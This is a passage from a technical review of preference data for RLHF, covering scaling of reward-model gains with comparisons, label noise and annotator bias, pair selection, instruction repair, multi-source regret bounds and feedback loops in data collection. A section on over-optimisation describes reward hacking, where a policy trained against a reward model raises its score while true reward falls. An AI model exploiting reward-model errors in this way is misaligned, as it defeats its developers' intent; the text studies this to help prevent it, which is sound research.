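The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √log M from log M much less clearly. For the two larger reward models with correct labels, √log M fitted significantly better, but for the smallest model the difference could be due to chance. The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the curve of √log M against log M departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. The choice matters more for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 74% of the earlier rise if the gain follows log M, and 59% if it follows √log M.

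The experiment also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts, because each new prompt added 300 comparisons. The researchers only reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy, without training a new one. On the four prompts they examined, the gold rewards weren't quite Gaussian and skewed towards low values, although the law still fitted well.

All the labels came from a machine, but there is some older evidence of a similar curve with human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, by Bai and colleagues, includes a formula in which reward-model accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. The formula fitted helpfulness data, but behaviour on another dataset was less predictable. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to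 72 billion parameters and found that more data kept improving predictions on tests with well-defined answers. It did not improve predictions of user votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, at any model size.

### Why noise leaves the form of the law unchanged

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with their noisy annotator, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The gain still grew roughly like √log M, though the fit was looser.

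The upper limit stays the same because its proof depends on the number of answers that appear in comparisons and doesn't require the labels to be right. Noise affects how close a developer can get to that limit. In the construction with 447 answers, each answer takes part in 446 comparisons, and the developer can rank the answers by the share of comparisons they win. If the noise scale β equals σ, an answer three standard deviations above the mean wins about 93% of its comparisons, with a standard error of about one percentage point. This places its reward within about 0.2 standard deviations.

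As M grows, this construction includes more answers and compares each one more often. The loss from choosing the wrong answer shrinks towards zero, while the reward of the best answer keeps rising. Noise therefore lowers the gain the theory can guarantee at a given M, by a factor that depends on β/σ, and makes the curve take longer to settle into its √log M shape. The proof's estimate of the loss is too cautious to be much help in predicting when that happens. With β equal to σ, the estimate falls below one standard deviation only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons, but in the experiment the shape was already recognisable by 300,000.

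The researchers plot the noisy results but don't give the lost reward as a number. Judging by the law, it should be moderate. If the errors had been equally common on all pairs, each comparison would be worth about a ninth of a correct one under the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule. Even a slightly larger cut, from 100,000 comparisons to 10,000, lowers the limit in the first table by only 16%.

### Over-optimisation and the right divergence budget

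A larger divergence budget lets the policy concentrate on answers with higher scores, but the scores contain errors. The top-scoring answer out of a handful is usually good, but the reward model is more likely to have overrated the top-scoring answer out of thousands. Past some point, further training raises the score while the true reward falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

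Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurements in 2022, using reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, their results followed

gold reward = d(a − bd) for best-of-N sampling

gold reward = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a is related to how fast the reward rises at first and b to how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. They chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

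Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. With best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. By a KL divergence of 16, the whole gain has disappeared. If a better reward model reduces b to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to a KL divergence of 6.25, so optimization can go further before the gold reward starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but they found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. The newer law fills this gap. Under it, K should grow in step with log(pM), because a budget of K lets the policy seek out one answer in e^K, while M comparisons contain at most about 2pM suitable answers. If K is smaller than this, the policy misses some of the available reward, and if K is larger, the policy increasingly chooses between answers based on errors in their scores. With ten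 times as many comparisons, K should rise by log 10, or about 2.3, which for best-of-N sampling means making N about ten times as large.

Under this rule, the right K depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a KL budget tuned for one would be wrong for the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

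Gao and colleagues also tested whether a developer could reuse old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. Training for four passes over the same data did not change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be specific to their set-up. Aouad and colleagues' results support that possibility, because their curve fits newer models from 600 comparisons upwards.

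If errors in the scores are Gaussian and independent of an answer's quality, the true reward keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues pointed this out and concluded that the decline they saw in true reward must have another cause.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the outcome of best-of-N sampling depends on the reward model's largest errors, assuming that true rewards have a maximum. With Gaussian errors, very large errors are so rare that an answer with an extreme score is still likely to be excellent, and the true reward approaches its maximum as N grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the true reward levels off. If they are more common still, an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error, and the true reward eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer. It can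 fall even further if the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers.

A reward model's average accuracy poorly predicts which of these will happen. At N = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, and errors in that range hardly affect the average. In one controlled test, Gui and colleagues gave a reward model the answers to maths problems without the questions. The share of correct choices peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower at N = 256. When they also gave the same model the questions, there was no statistically supported decline. Across 65 combinations of real tasks and reward models, with up to 32 answers per prompt, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Over-optimisation is therefore a risk, but many reward models don't show it at values of N that are practical for developers.

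### Pairs that teach little

The scaling law gives every comparison equal weight, although a policy learns much more from some pairs than from others. If a model gives two nearly identical answers, a correct label provides almost no information about how the model should change. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) studied how a developer should choose pairs when generating answers is cheap and labelling them is expensive. They point out that if all the candidate answers are near-duplicates, there are some things a policy can't learn from them, however many comparisons are collected.

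They proved that, after n comparisons, the gap between a policy trained with DPO and the best possible policy is at most a constant times

tr(I Σ⁺)/n

The matrix I measures how much each possible change in the model's parameters affects the final policy. The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ along each of those directions, and Σ⁺ is its inverse. The trace, tr, adds up the results. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, so fitting the policy a different way would not avoid the problem.

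Suppose an answer's reward depends equally on accuracy and tone. If the chosen pairs vary by 0.5 in each, the trace is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. If they vary by 0.9 in tone and only 0.1 in accuracy, it is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1. The second set of pairs needs 2.8 times as many comparisons to bring the policy equally close to the best one. Most of the extra labels are needed to learn how accuracy affects the reward, because each pair provides little information about it.

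A gap proportional to 1/n shrinks much faster than one might expect from the √log M law, because the two results concern different targets. Han and colleagues fix the model's features and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so there is one best policy to approach. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, new comparisons bring in new answers, so the best attainable reward keeps rising. Under both results, each additional comparison is worth less than the one before.

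In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 candidate answers per prompt, choosing pairs to minimise the trace left a gap 4% to 44% smaller than one rival method's and 58% to 61% smaller than another's. In other simulations, choosing answers that the starting policy was likely to give worked poorly, and in one of them extra comparisons hardly helped. The researchers also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on about half of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. An AI judge preferred the model's answers more often when the researchers chose the pairs by their criterion than when they chose them arbitrarily. They didn't test larger models, for which the theory's assumptions may hold only approximately.

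Several studies of language models suggest that pairs with a clear difference in quality are more useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model and always labelling the larger model's answer as better. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 billion or 14 billion made the trained model worse. The larger model's answer probably wasn't always better in those pairs, so wrong labels may explain part of the damage. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose pairs with large predicted quality gaps as labels came in, and matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

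A large gap between the two answers isn't enough if every pair differs in the same way. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on answers from a single pair of models improved benchmark scores by less than one point on average. A dataset made with many pairs of models improved them by 2.0 points, and an existing mixed dataset by 3.2. These results are consistent with Han and colleagues' theory, since a single pair of models may differ along only a few of the directions that matter.

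Variety in prompts may matter too. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment on writing sonnets. Training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no improvement, while training on 65 pairs from 65 prompts brought a slight one, though the differences were small enough to be chance. More data can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, found that performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data. A developer who keeps adding the same kind of pair may therefore improve one ability at the expense of another.

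### Poor instructions

Choosing pairs well can't help much if none of the candidate answers is good. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the quality of the preferred answers has the largest effect on the trained policy, and the quality of the rejected answers matters less. The instruction partly determines how good the preferred answers can be. If a user asks a model to summarise an article but forgets to include it, annotators can only compare failed attempts.

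Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, measured this effect on 1,500 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They sorted the instructions by quality and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer each one many times. Both the best and the worst answers scored higher when the instruction was clear and complete. Generating more answers to a poor instruction didn't close the gap.

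They then used GPT-4o to repair weak instructions before collecting any preferences. They generated two answers to each instruction and flagged the instruction if the lower-scoring answer fell below a threshold. GPT-4o rated flagged instructions on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer them, and rewrote them accordingly. They repeated this up to three times on 32,000 instructions.

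The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length. On this benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Model and training method | Original instructions | Repaired instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 16.8% | 17.4% |

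SimPO is a variant of DPO. The gains were large for Llama and small for Mistral. Under DPO, Mistral's average scores on the two other benchmarks fell slightly, although its win rates on both rose. Discarding weak instructions instead of repairing them lowered the Llama model's win rate under DPO to 9.0%. Repairs cost about $0.0026 per instruction, so repairing all 32,000 once would cost roughly $80, far less than having people label that many new comparisons.

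Part of the improvement may come from using the same reward model to flag weak instructions and to label preferences. When a different reward model supplied the labels, the gain for Llama under DPO shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 2.2. Rewriting an instruction can also change what the user asked for. Human reviewers judged that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the original task, so in about one case in nine, annotators would be comparing answers to a different request.

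## Annotator errors that more data does not average out

Clear instructions and well-chosen pairs don't help much if annotators share a mistaken idea of what makes an answer good. Extra comparisons don't help much either, because the error is systematic.

Suppose a developer uses N votes to estimate how often careful readers would choose one answer over another. Each vote contains random scatter with variance v, and the voters share a lean that shifts their average by b. The scatter averages out but the lean doesn't, so the mean squared error of the estimate is

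b² + v/N

Buying more comparisons shrinks only the second term. The first, b², is a floor that the error can't go below, however large N grows.

Suppose one answer to a question is short and complete, and the other is long and padded. Careful readers choose the short one 60% of the time. The actual annotators are in a hurry, and for 30% of their votes they pick the longer answer without reading. The short answer then gets 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the votes, so b is −0.18. The variance of a single vote is 0.42 × 0.58, about 0.24.

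| Votes | b² | v/N | Typical error | Chance that the majority picks the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 23 points | 71% |
| 101 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 19 points | 95% |
| 1,001 | 0.032 | 0.0002 | 18 points | Over 99.9% |

Eight votes from careful readers would have a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 17 percentage points, which no number of hurried votes can match. A reward model fitted to the hurried votes would score the long answer 0.32 points higher, although careful votes would put the short one 0.41 points ahead. Because every answer has a length, the model can also score long answers higher on prompts that nobody has judged.

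The error rate alone doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose the better answer is longer in half of all pairs and shorter in the other half. The hurried annotators give the better answer 72% of the votes when it is longer and 42% when it is shorter, which averages 57%. Random slips in 15% of labels would also give the better answer 57% of the votes, but on every pair. With enough votes, a developer would rank every pair correctly if the annotators slipped at random, but only half of them if the annotators favoured length.

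### How often annotators err

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that flags a label when a model that wasn't trained on it confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Kind of label | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of the harm in an answer | 1.4% |
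| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of an answer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model's overall score for an answer | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue | Which of two answers is better | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments got more votes | 47.8% |

The two high figures probably overstate how often comparisons are wrong, so SHP's 355,000 labels are probably worth more than the roughly 700 error-free ones that its figure implies under the squared rule. Pan and colleagues score one answer at a time, which requires a label for each answer. The last two datasets record only choices, so they presumably counted each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad. If an annotator correctly picks the less bad of two bad answers, the comparison is right, but the label "good" on the chosen answer looks like an error.

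If the 39% figure for Anthropic's dataset reflected only random labeling errors, even a perfect model would match only 61% of held-out labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues trained a model on this dataset with DPO, and it matched 72% (*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, 2024). Random errors can therefore make up at most about 28% of the labels. Any further errors would have to follow a pattern that a model can learn to predict.

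Yeh and colleagues also made their own estimate for this dataset. They chose eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench and counted how many agreed with each human label. All eight agreed with 37% of the labels, four to seven with another 37%, one to three with 19%, and none with the remaining 7%. The last two groups add up to 26%, close to the share of wrong labels that Im and Li cite for this dataset. These two groups made up a larger share of the harmlessness labels (39%) than of the helpfulness labels (21%).

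Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, so the researchers had three people review 40 pairs from each of the four groups. The reviewers could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The more reward models disagreed with a label, the more often the reviewers did. All eight models disagreed with the label in one case where a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator had preferred the response that advised asking the dog over the one that suggested a bed and some toys.

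Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the reviewers' explanations. The first column of figures covers pairs where all eight models and most reviewers disagreed with the label. The second covers pairs where most reviewers said both answers were bad, and the third covers pairs where the reviewers disagreed with each other.

| Source of unreliability | Label opposed | Both answers bad | Reviewers split |
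|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question that is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Plain mistakes dominate only the first of these columns. The eight models unanimously opposed just 7.1% of the labels, and the plain mistakes among those amount to at most 4.5% of the dataset. The labels that divided the models probably include more mistakes, but they also include many questions of taste and many pairs with two bad answers. The share of labels that are simply wrong could therefore be well below 26%.

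### When a model judges the annotators

Both studies use models trained on preferences to evaluate human annotators. Yeh and colleagues call their eight models "gold", but note that such models typically learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose scores come from another AI model. They also acknowledge that the models may not match true human preferences. If all eight are biased toward long or confident answers, they will outvote an annotator who recognized that such an answer was poor, and their eight votes will be little more informative than one. Pan and colleagues face a similar problem because they represent each text by the internal activations of an existing reward model.

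Even a simulator's own reward can be a poor standard for measuring annotator error. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, asked two Gemini language models to judge written descriptions of flights in LunarLander, a simulated task in which a policy fires engines to land a craft on a pad. When one craft had crashed and the other hadn't, the judges ranked the pair almost perfectly. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the simulator's reward only 62% to 66% of the time. But in 76% of the flights that ran out of time, the craft was standing motionless on both legs. The simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a rule that the judges' instructions didn't mention. Much of the measured error therefore came from a difference between the reward and the stated goal.

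### Disagreement that is not error

Several of Yeh and colleagues' six sources aren't mistakes. If a user asks what to do on a trip, one answer may suggest shopping and another a zoo. Two annotators who choose differently can both be right about what they would enjoy. A thousand more votes would precisely measure the share of annotators who prefer zoos, but that share depends on whom the developer hired and is weak evidence of what the user wants.

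Pairs with two bad answers raise a different problem. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam, an annotator who has to pick one may choose at random or go by a trivial detail. Extra votes settle near an even split if annotators choose at random, but they teach the reward model that the detail matters if annotators go by it. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators answer "both are bad" so that developers can leave such pairs out of training.

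Hiring experts should reduce plain mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences.

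The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on most other topics, and least about responses on ADHD.

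Interviews showed that much of this disagreement came from different professional standards. One of the eight scales measured how well a response made clear the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 responses at 2. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4. The stricter one gave 163 of those a 2, and averaging the two scores would give a 3, which matches neither standard.

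More raters would make the average more stable but not more meaningful. Across all eight qualities, a single psychiatrist's rating had a reliability of 0.27, and the average of three had a reliability of 0.53. By the standard formula, the average of thirty psychiatrists who disagreed in the same way would have a reliability of about 0.92, so another thirty with the same mix of standards would produce nearly the same scores. But the scores would still be a blend of those standards, weighted by how many psychiatrists held each one.

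These results may overstate how much experts would disagree in comparisons. A strict rater marks down both answers in a pair, so the strictness cancels out when the rater only has to say which is better. But on the scale for AI's limits, the strictest psychiatrist would have called at least 85% of pairs a tie, because they gave almost every answer the same score. The study also had only three raters, so it can't show how common such differences are among psychiatrists.

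### When the pattern matters more than the rate

Yu tested how the pattern of errors affects training while keeping the error rate roughly constant. A program compared flights in LunarLander, using the simulator's reward as the truth. Within groups of eight flights that began from the same state, it compared each pair on what happened from a given moment onwards. The policy learned directly from these comparisons, without a reward model. An action became more likely if the rest of the flight won most of its comparisons.

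Yu then corrupted the labels in four ways, each with an error rate of about 25%. The table gives the average final return over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Errors in the labels | Basic method | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 |
| Independent flips | 70 ± 79 | 259 ± 6 |
| Only on near-ties | 258 ± 6 | 261 ± 8 |
| Favouring the flight shown first | 250 ± 12 | 263 ± 6 |
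| Favouring the flight shown first when unsure | 249 ± 10 | 263 ± 6 |

Independent flips ruined the basic method, while the three patterned kinds of error hardly affected it. Yu's explanation is that independent flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. A 25% flip rate therefore halves the weight of every comparison, including one between a crash and a perfect landing. If the errors fall only on near-ties, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight, and mistakes affect only pairs in which the choice makes little difference.

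A preference for the flight shown first is harmless on average because the order of presentation is unrelated to what the policy did, so these errors add scatter without favouring any particular action. Nishimori and colleagues' result about annotators who favour one side of the screen rests on the same idea. Errors from annotators who favour long answers don't average out, because the policy can change the length of its answers.

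The halved signal can't fully explain the collapse. By the squared rule, comparisons with 25% random errors carry a quarter as much information as error-free ones. In a separate test with correct labels, the same basic method kept 98% of its return with only about 1.5% of the comparisons, so losing three-quarters of the information should have done little harm. The wide confidence interval also shows that the ten runs ended very differently.

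The critic is a second model, trained on the same comparisons, that predicts from the situations of two flights which will do better. Its prediction is subtracted from the label, so an action gets credit only for doing better than the critic predicted from the situation. Yu proved that this leaves the average update unchanged, provided the critic hasn't yet learned from the current batch. The critic helps by reducing scatter in the updates, which would explain why it helped most against independent flips.

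The ordering of the error types may not carry over to other tasks. In Acrobot, a policy swings a two-jointed arm upwards, and returns closer to zero are better. The version with the critic averaged −86 with correct labels and −101 with independent flips. It did worse when the annotator favoured whichever option came first, averaging −142 when the annotator did so regularly and −177 when the annotator did so only if unsure. One run out of ten failed in the first of these two cases and two out of ten in the second, so the differences could be due to chance.

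Errors on near-ties are also harmless only if there are enough clear pairs to learn from. Yu trained another lander on a Gemini model's judgments, this time also requiring it to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge had picked the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs. But almost every flight crashes early in training, so the judge mostly compared crashes. In the first attempt, the flight descriptions left out speed and leg contact, and every flight in all five runs crashed throughout training.

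Even with fuller descriptions, the judge was right about similar crashes only 53% of the time. The policies learned to finish on the left in 99% of the flights that didn't crash, but landed only 27% of the time. Policies trained on correct comparisons at the same intervals landed 92% of the time. The judge's high accuracy in the first test was misleading because it came from pairs that rarely occurred early in training.

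### When most labels lean the wrong way

Errors that depend on the content of the answers can do much more damage. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, studied questions that lead people into well-known reasoning errors. In a classic example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers paired correct answers with tempting wrong ones and labelled the wrong answer as better in three out of four comparisons.

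A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training and 1.8% after standard training on these labels. A quarter of the labels had favoured the correct answer, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so a three-to-one majority for wrong answers led the model to answer wrongly almost every time. The trained model scored 47.9% when there were equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, and 1.8% again when there were five wrong labels for every correct one.

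The researchers then had an AI judge estimate how likely each label was to reflect a reasoning error, and gave suspicious labels less weight. This raised the score on the three-to-one data to 67.6%, but the gain depended on the judge recognising the error. For the four types of bias on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The correction therefore relied on information that the labels didn't contain. A filter that only checks whether labels agree with those of similar answers, by contrast, could let a consistent bias through. Because the researchers simulated the biased labels, the experiment shows how a biased majority affects training but not how often annotators produce one.

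### What correct comparisons leave out

Even correct comparisons can fail to determine the true rating. Suppose two AI models rate the politeness of a message at 3 and 4, and an annotator says that 4 is closer to the truth. The true rating must be above 3.5, but it could be 4 or 9. Asking again gives the same answer, so if both models underestimate politeness, repeating the comparison won't show by how much.

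In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between such comparisons and more expensive true labels when estimating a statistical quantity, such as how strongly hedging words are related to politeness. They found that if true labels are absent or make up a negligible share of the data, the estimator is inconsistent, meaning it doesn't settle on the right value as the data grow. Once there are enough true labels, whether to buy comparisons as well depends on how much information they add for their price.

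The analysis assumes that each comparison follows from the true label by a known rule, such as "the closer rating wins", so annotators make no mistakes. It also assumes that whether an item gets labeled depends only on information already available for every item. The researchers tested the method on real data, but they derived the comparisons from human politeness scores instead of asking people to compare.

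Even given this result, RLHF doesn't always need true labels. A reward model only has to predict which answer people prefer, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the share of votes can also be used to calculate the size of the gap between the two answers. True labels matter when a developer needs to know whether an answer is correct, not just whether it is better than the alternative.

### Several imperfect sources

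A developer could also collect labels from several sources, such as crowd workers, experts and AI models, in the hope that their biases differ. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) works out how far this can help. In each of K rounds, a policy produces one behaviour, a fixed reference policy produces another, and M sources each say which is better. An ideal judge would prefer the first behaviour with some probability, and each source's probability may differ from that. The paper assumes that the sizes of these differences, summed over all rounds, total at most ω for each source. This limit is called the deviation budget.

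They measure performance by regret. In each round, this is the gap between the best policy's chance of beating the reference policy, according to the ideal judge, and the chosen policy's chance. For their algorithm, the total regret grows no faster than

√(K/M) + ω

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the complexity of the task. The first term comes from random errors and shrinks as sources are added. The second comes from the sources' deviations, and adding sources doesn't reduce it.

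Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and every source is off by one percentage point in each, so that ω = 100. With four sources, the two terms are 50 and 100. With 100 sources, they are 10 and 100, so 25 times as many labels reduce the total by only about a quarter. If the same deviation continues for a million rounds with four sources, the average regret per round falls from 0.015 to 0.0105, but it can't fall below 0.01 however many rounds are added, a limit that corresponds to the floor b² in the voting example.

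The researchers also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the larger of the two terms. For the second term, they imagine two actions whose probabilities of beating the reference differ by only ω/K. Every source answers by tossing a coin, which hides this difference while keeping each source within its deviation budget. Any algorithm will then choose the worse action about half the time on average, which adds up to a regret of about ω/2. Adding more sources would not reduce this regret, because they would also answer by tossing a coin.

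Pooling the labels can be much worse. The researchers constructed a case in which a standard method that treats every label as unbiased has a regret of order ω√K, up to a maximum of K. In the example with 10,000 rounds, ω√K already equals the maximum of 10,000. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons where its current estimates are uncertain, because a small bias can distort those estimates most.

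These guarantees require a known formula for turning reward gaps into preference probabilities. They also require the sources to judge each pair independently. Sources may share a bias, which counts towards ω, but they must not copy each other's answers. The developer must also know an upper limit on ω, because the guarantees fail if ω exceeds it. The simple form of the bound applies when the reward depends linearly on fixed features and the developer knows the environment's responses to actions. If the policy has to learn those responses too, the regret includes another term that grows with √K. Extra sources don't reduce this term because they all judge the same two behaviours.

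The theory also assumes a single ideal judge and counts every departure from that judge as an imperfection. To give ω a value for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, a developer would first have to decide whose standard was ideal. The other two psychiatrists' professional judgment would then count towards ω as error where they disagreed with it.

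## How early reward-model errors misdirect later data collection

When developers collect comparisons in a loop, a wrong label can change both how the reward model scores outputs and which outputs annotators see next.

Suppose a policy writes summaries, half of them concise and half padded. The concise ones are better, and annotators prefer them in 70% of comparisons with padded ones. The developer starts with five such comparisons. By chance, three of the five labels favour the padded summary, so the reward model gives padded summaries a higher score. The developer then uses best-of-N sampling with N = 4, which generates four summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. A concise summary is kept only if all four are concise, which happens once in 16 times.

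In the next round, annotators compare these new outputs, and most pairs contain two padded summaries. The labels can show which padded summary is better, but they provide no information about concise ones.

| N | Concise share of outputs | Pairs with one of each kind | New comparisons needed to correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 13 |
| 4 | 6% | 12% | 43 |
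| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 640 |

The last column is the average number of comparisons needed to turn the 3–2 vote for padded summaries into a one-vote lead for concise ones. Only mixed pairs change the tally, each by 0.4 votes on average (0.7 − 0.3), and it has to move by two. This takes ten comparisons if the policy hasn't changed, but about 640 at N = 8. The errors are random and still average out, but 64 times more slowly, because the policy rarely produces the summaries needed to correct them.

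A developer can avoid this delay by taking one summary in each pair from the original policy. That summary is concise half the time, so half of all pairs are mixed, whatever N is. Using a small N until more labels have come in also helps.

### Dropping the better option for good

In the extreme case, the loser of a comparison never appears in another pair. With a single label at a 30% error rate, the developer then discards the better option 30% of the time. With a majority vote of five such labels, this happens only when at least three are wrong, or 16% of the time. A single label at a 10% error rate therefore protects the better option more than five of the less reliable labels do.

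It takes nine labels at a 30% error rate to match one at 10%. The squared rule gives four because it applies to large numbers of votes on close pairs. Here, careful annotators would all choose the same option, and only a few votes decide the outcome.

Once a comparison eliminates the better option, later labels can't restore it, however many or accurate they are, because they only rank the options that remain. The risk of losing the best option grows with each round of elimination. In a knockout among eight options, the best one has to win three comparisons in a row. It does so 34% of the time with one label per comparison at a 30% error rate, 59% with five such labels per comparison, and 73% with one label per comparison at a 10% error rate.

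Reinforcement learning rarely removes a behaviour completely, because the divergence budget keeps the policy near its starting point. But on tasks with several stages, an early failure can have a similar effect. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that if a robot has to grasp a block and then move it, annotators can give feedback on the moving only after the robot has learned to grasp. If the robot doesn't learn to grasp from the early labels, the later pairs can't show it carrying the block.

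Yu's simulated lander had a similar problem. Most flights kept ending in crashes, so the AI judge received few of the landings it could rank well.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, found that performance dropped sharply when a policy began to learn from noisy comparisons. They built on PEBBLE, a 2021 method that first trains a simulated robot without labels, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states so that the first pairs sent to annotators will show varied behaviour. PEBBLE then switches to a reward model trained on comparisons. When 30% of the comparisons were wrong, both a two-legged and a four-legged walking robot got worse right after the switch.

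The researchers traced the drop to how PEBBLE makes this switch. It keeps the policy from the first phase but resets the Q-network, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow each action. The new Q-network learns from a reward model fitted to noisy labels, and its poor predictions cause the policy to lose what it had learned.

Cheng and colleagues use a warm start to reduce the drop in performance between the two phases of training. During the first phase, they train the reward model to predict the reward the robot gets for reaching unfamiliar states. They then carry the reward model, the Q-network and the policy into the second phase. With the warm start, the drop was smaller and the robots recovered faster. They combined it with a filter that drops or reverses labels the reward model rates as implausible, and tested each part with a 30% label error rate.

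| Version | Walking robot (return) | Button-pressing robot (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| With warm start | 483 | 26% |
| With label filter | 457 | 65% |
| With both | 741 | 80% |

For the walking robot, neither the filter nor the warm start helped much alone, but together they raised the return by about 70%. This makes sense because the filter depends on the reward model. If the model is wrong early on, the filter can discard correct labels and keep wrong ones, so early errors can also determine which later labels are kept. For the button-pressing robot, which learned from 20,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, the filter worked fairly well without a warm start. These results are averages over five runs, which varied widely.

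The experiment shows that a poor reward model can damage a policy, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether the damaged policy then supplied less useful pairs. The warm start also preserves the Q-network as well as giving the reward model a better starting point, so part of the original drop may come from resetting the Q-network and not from wrong labels.

The same researchers tested the full method with people. Five students who knew nothing about robotics judged clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. With 100 labels, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row. By the squared rule, 100 labels with 40% random errors are worth only four error-free ones, so many of the disagreements were probably not random errors. The students may have judged backflips by different standards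 from the experts' reward function, or disagreed with it mainly on close pairs.

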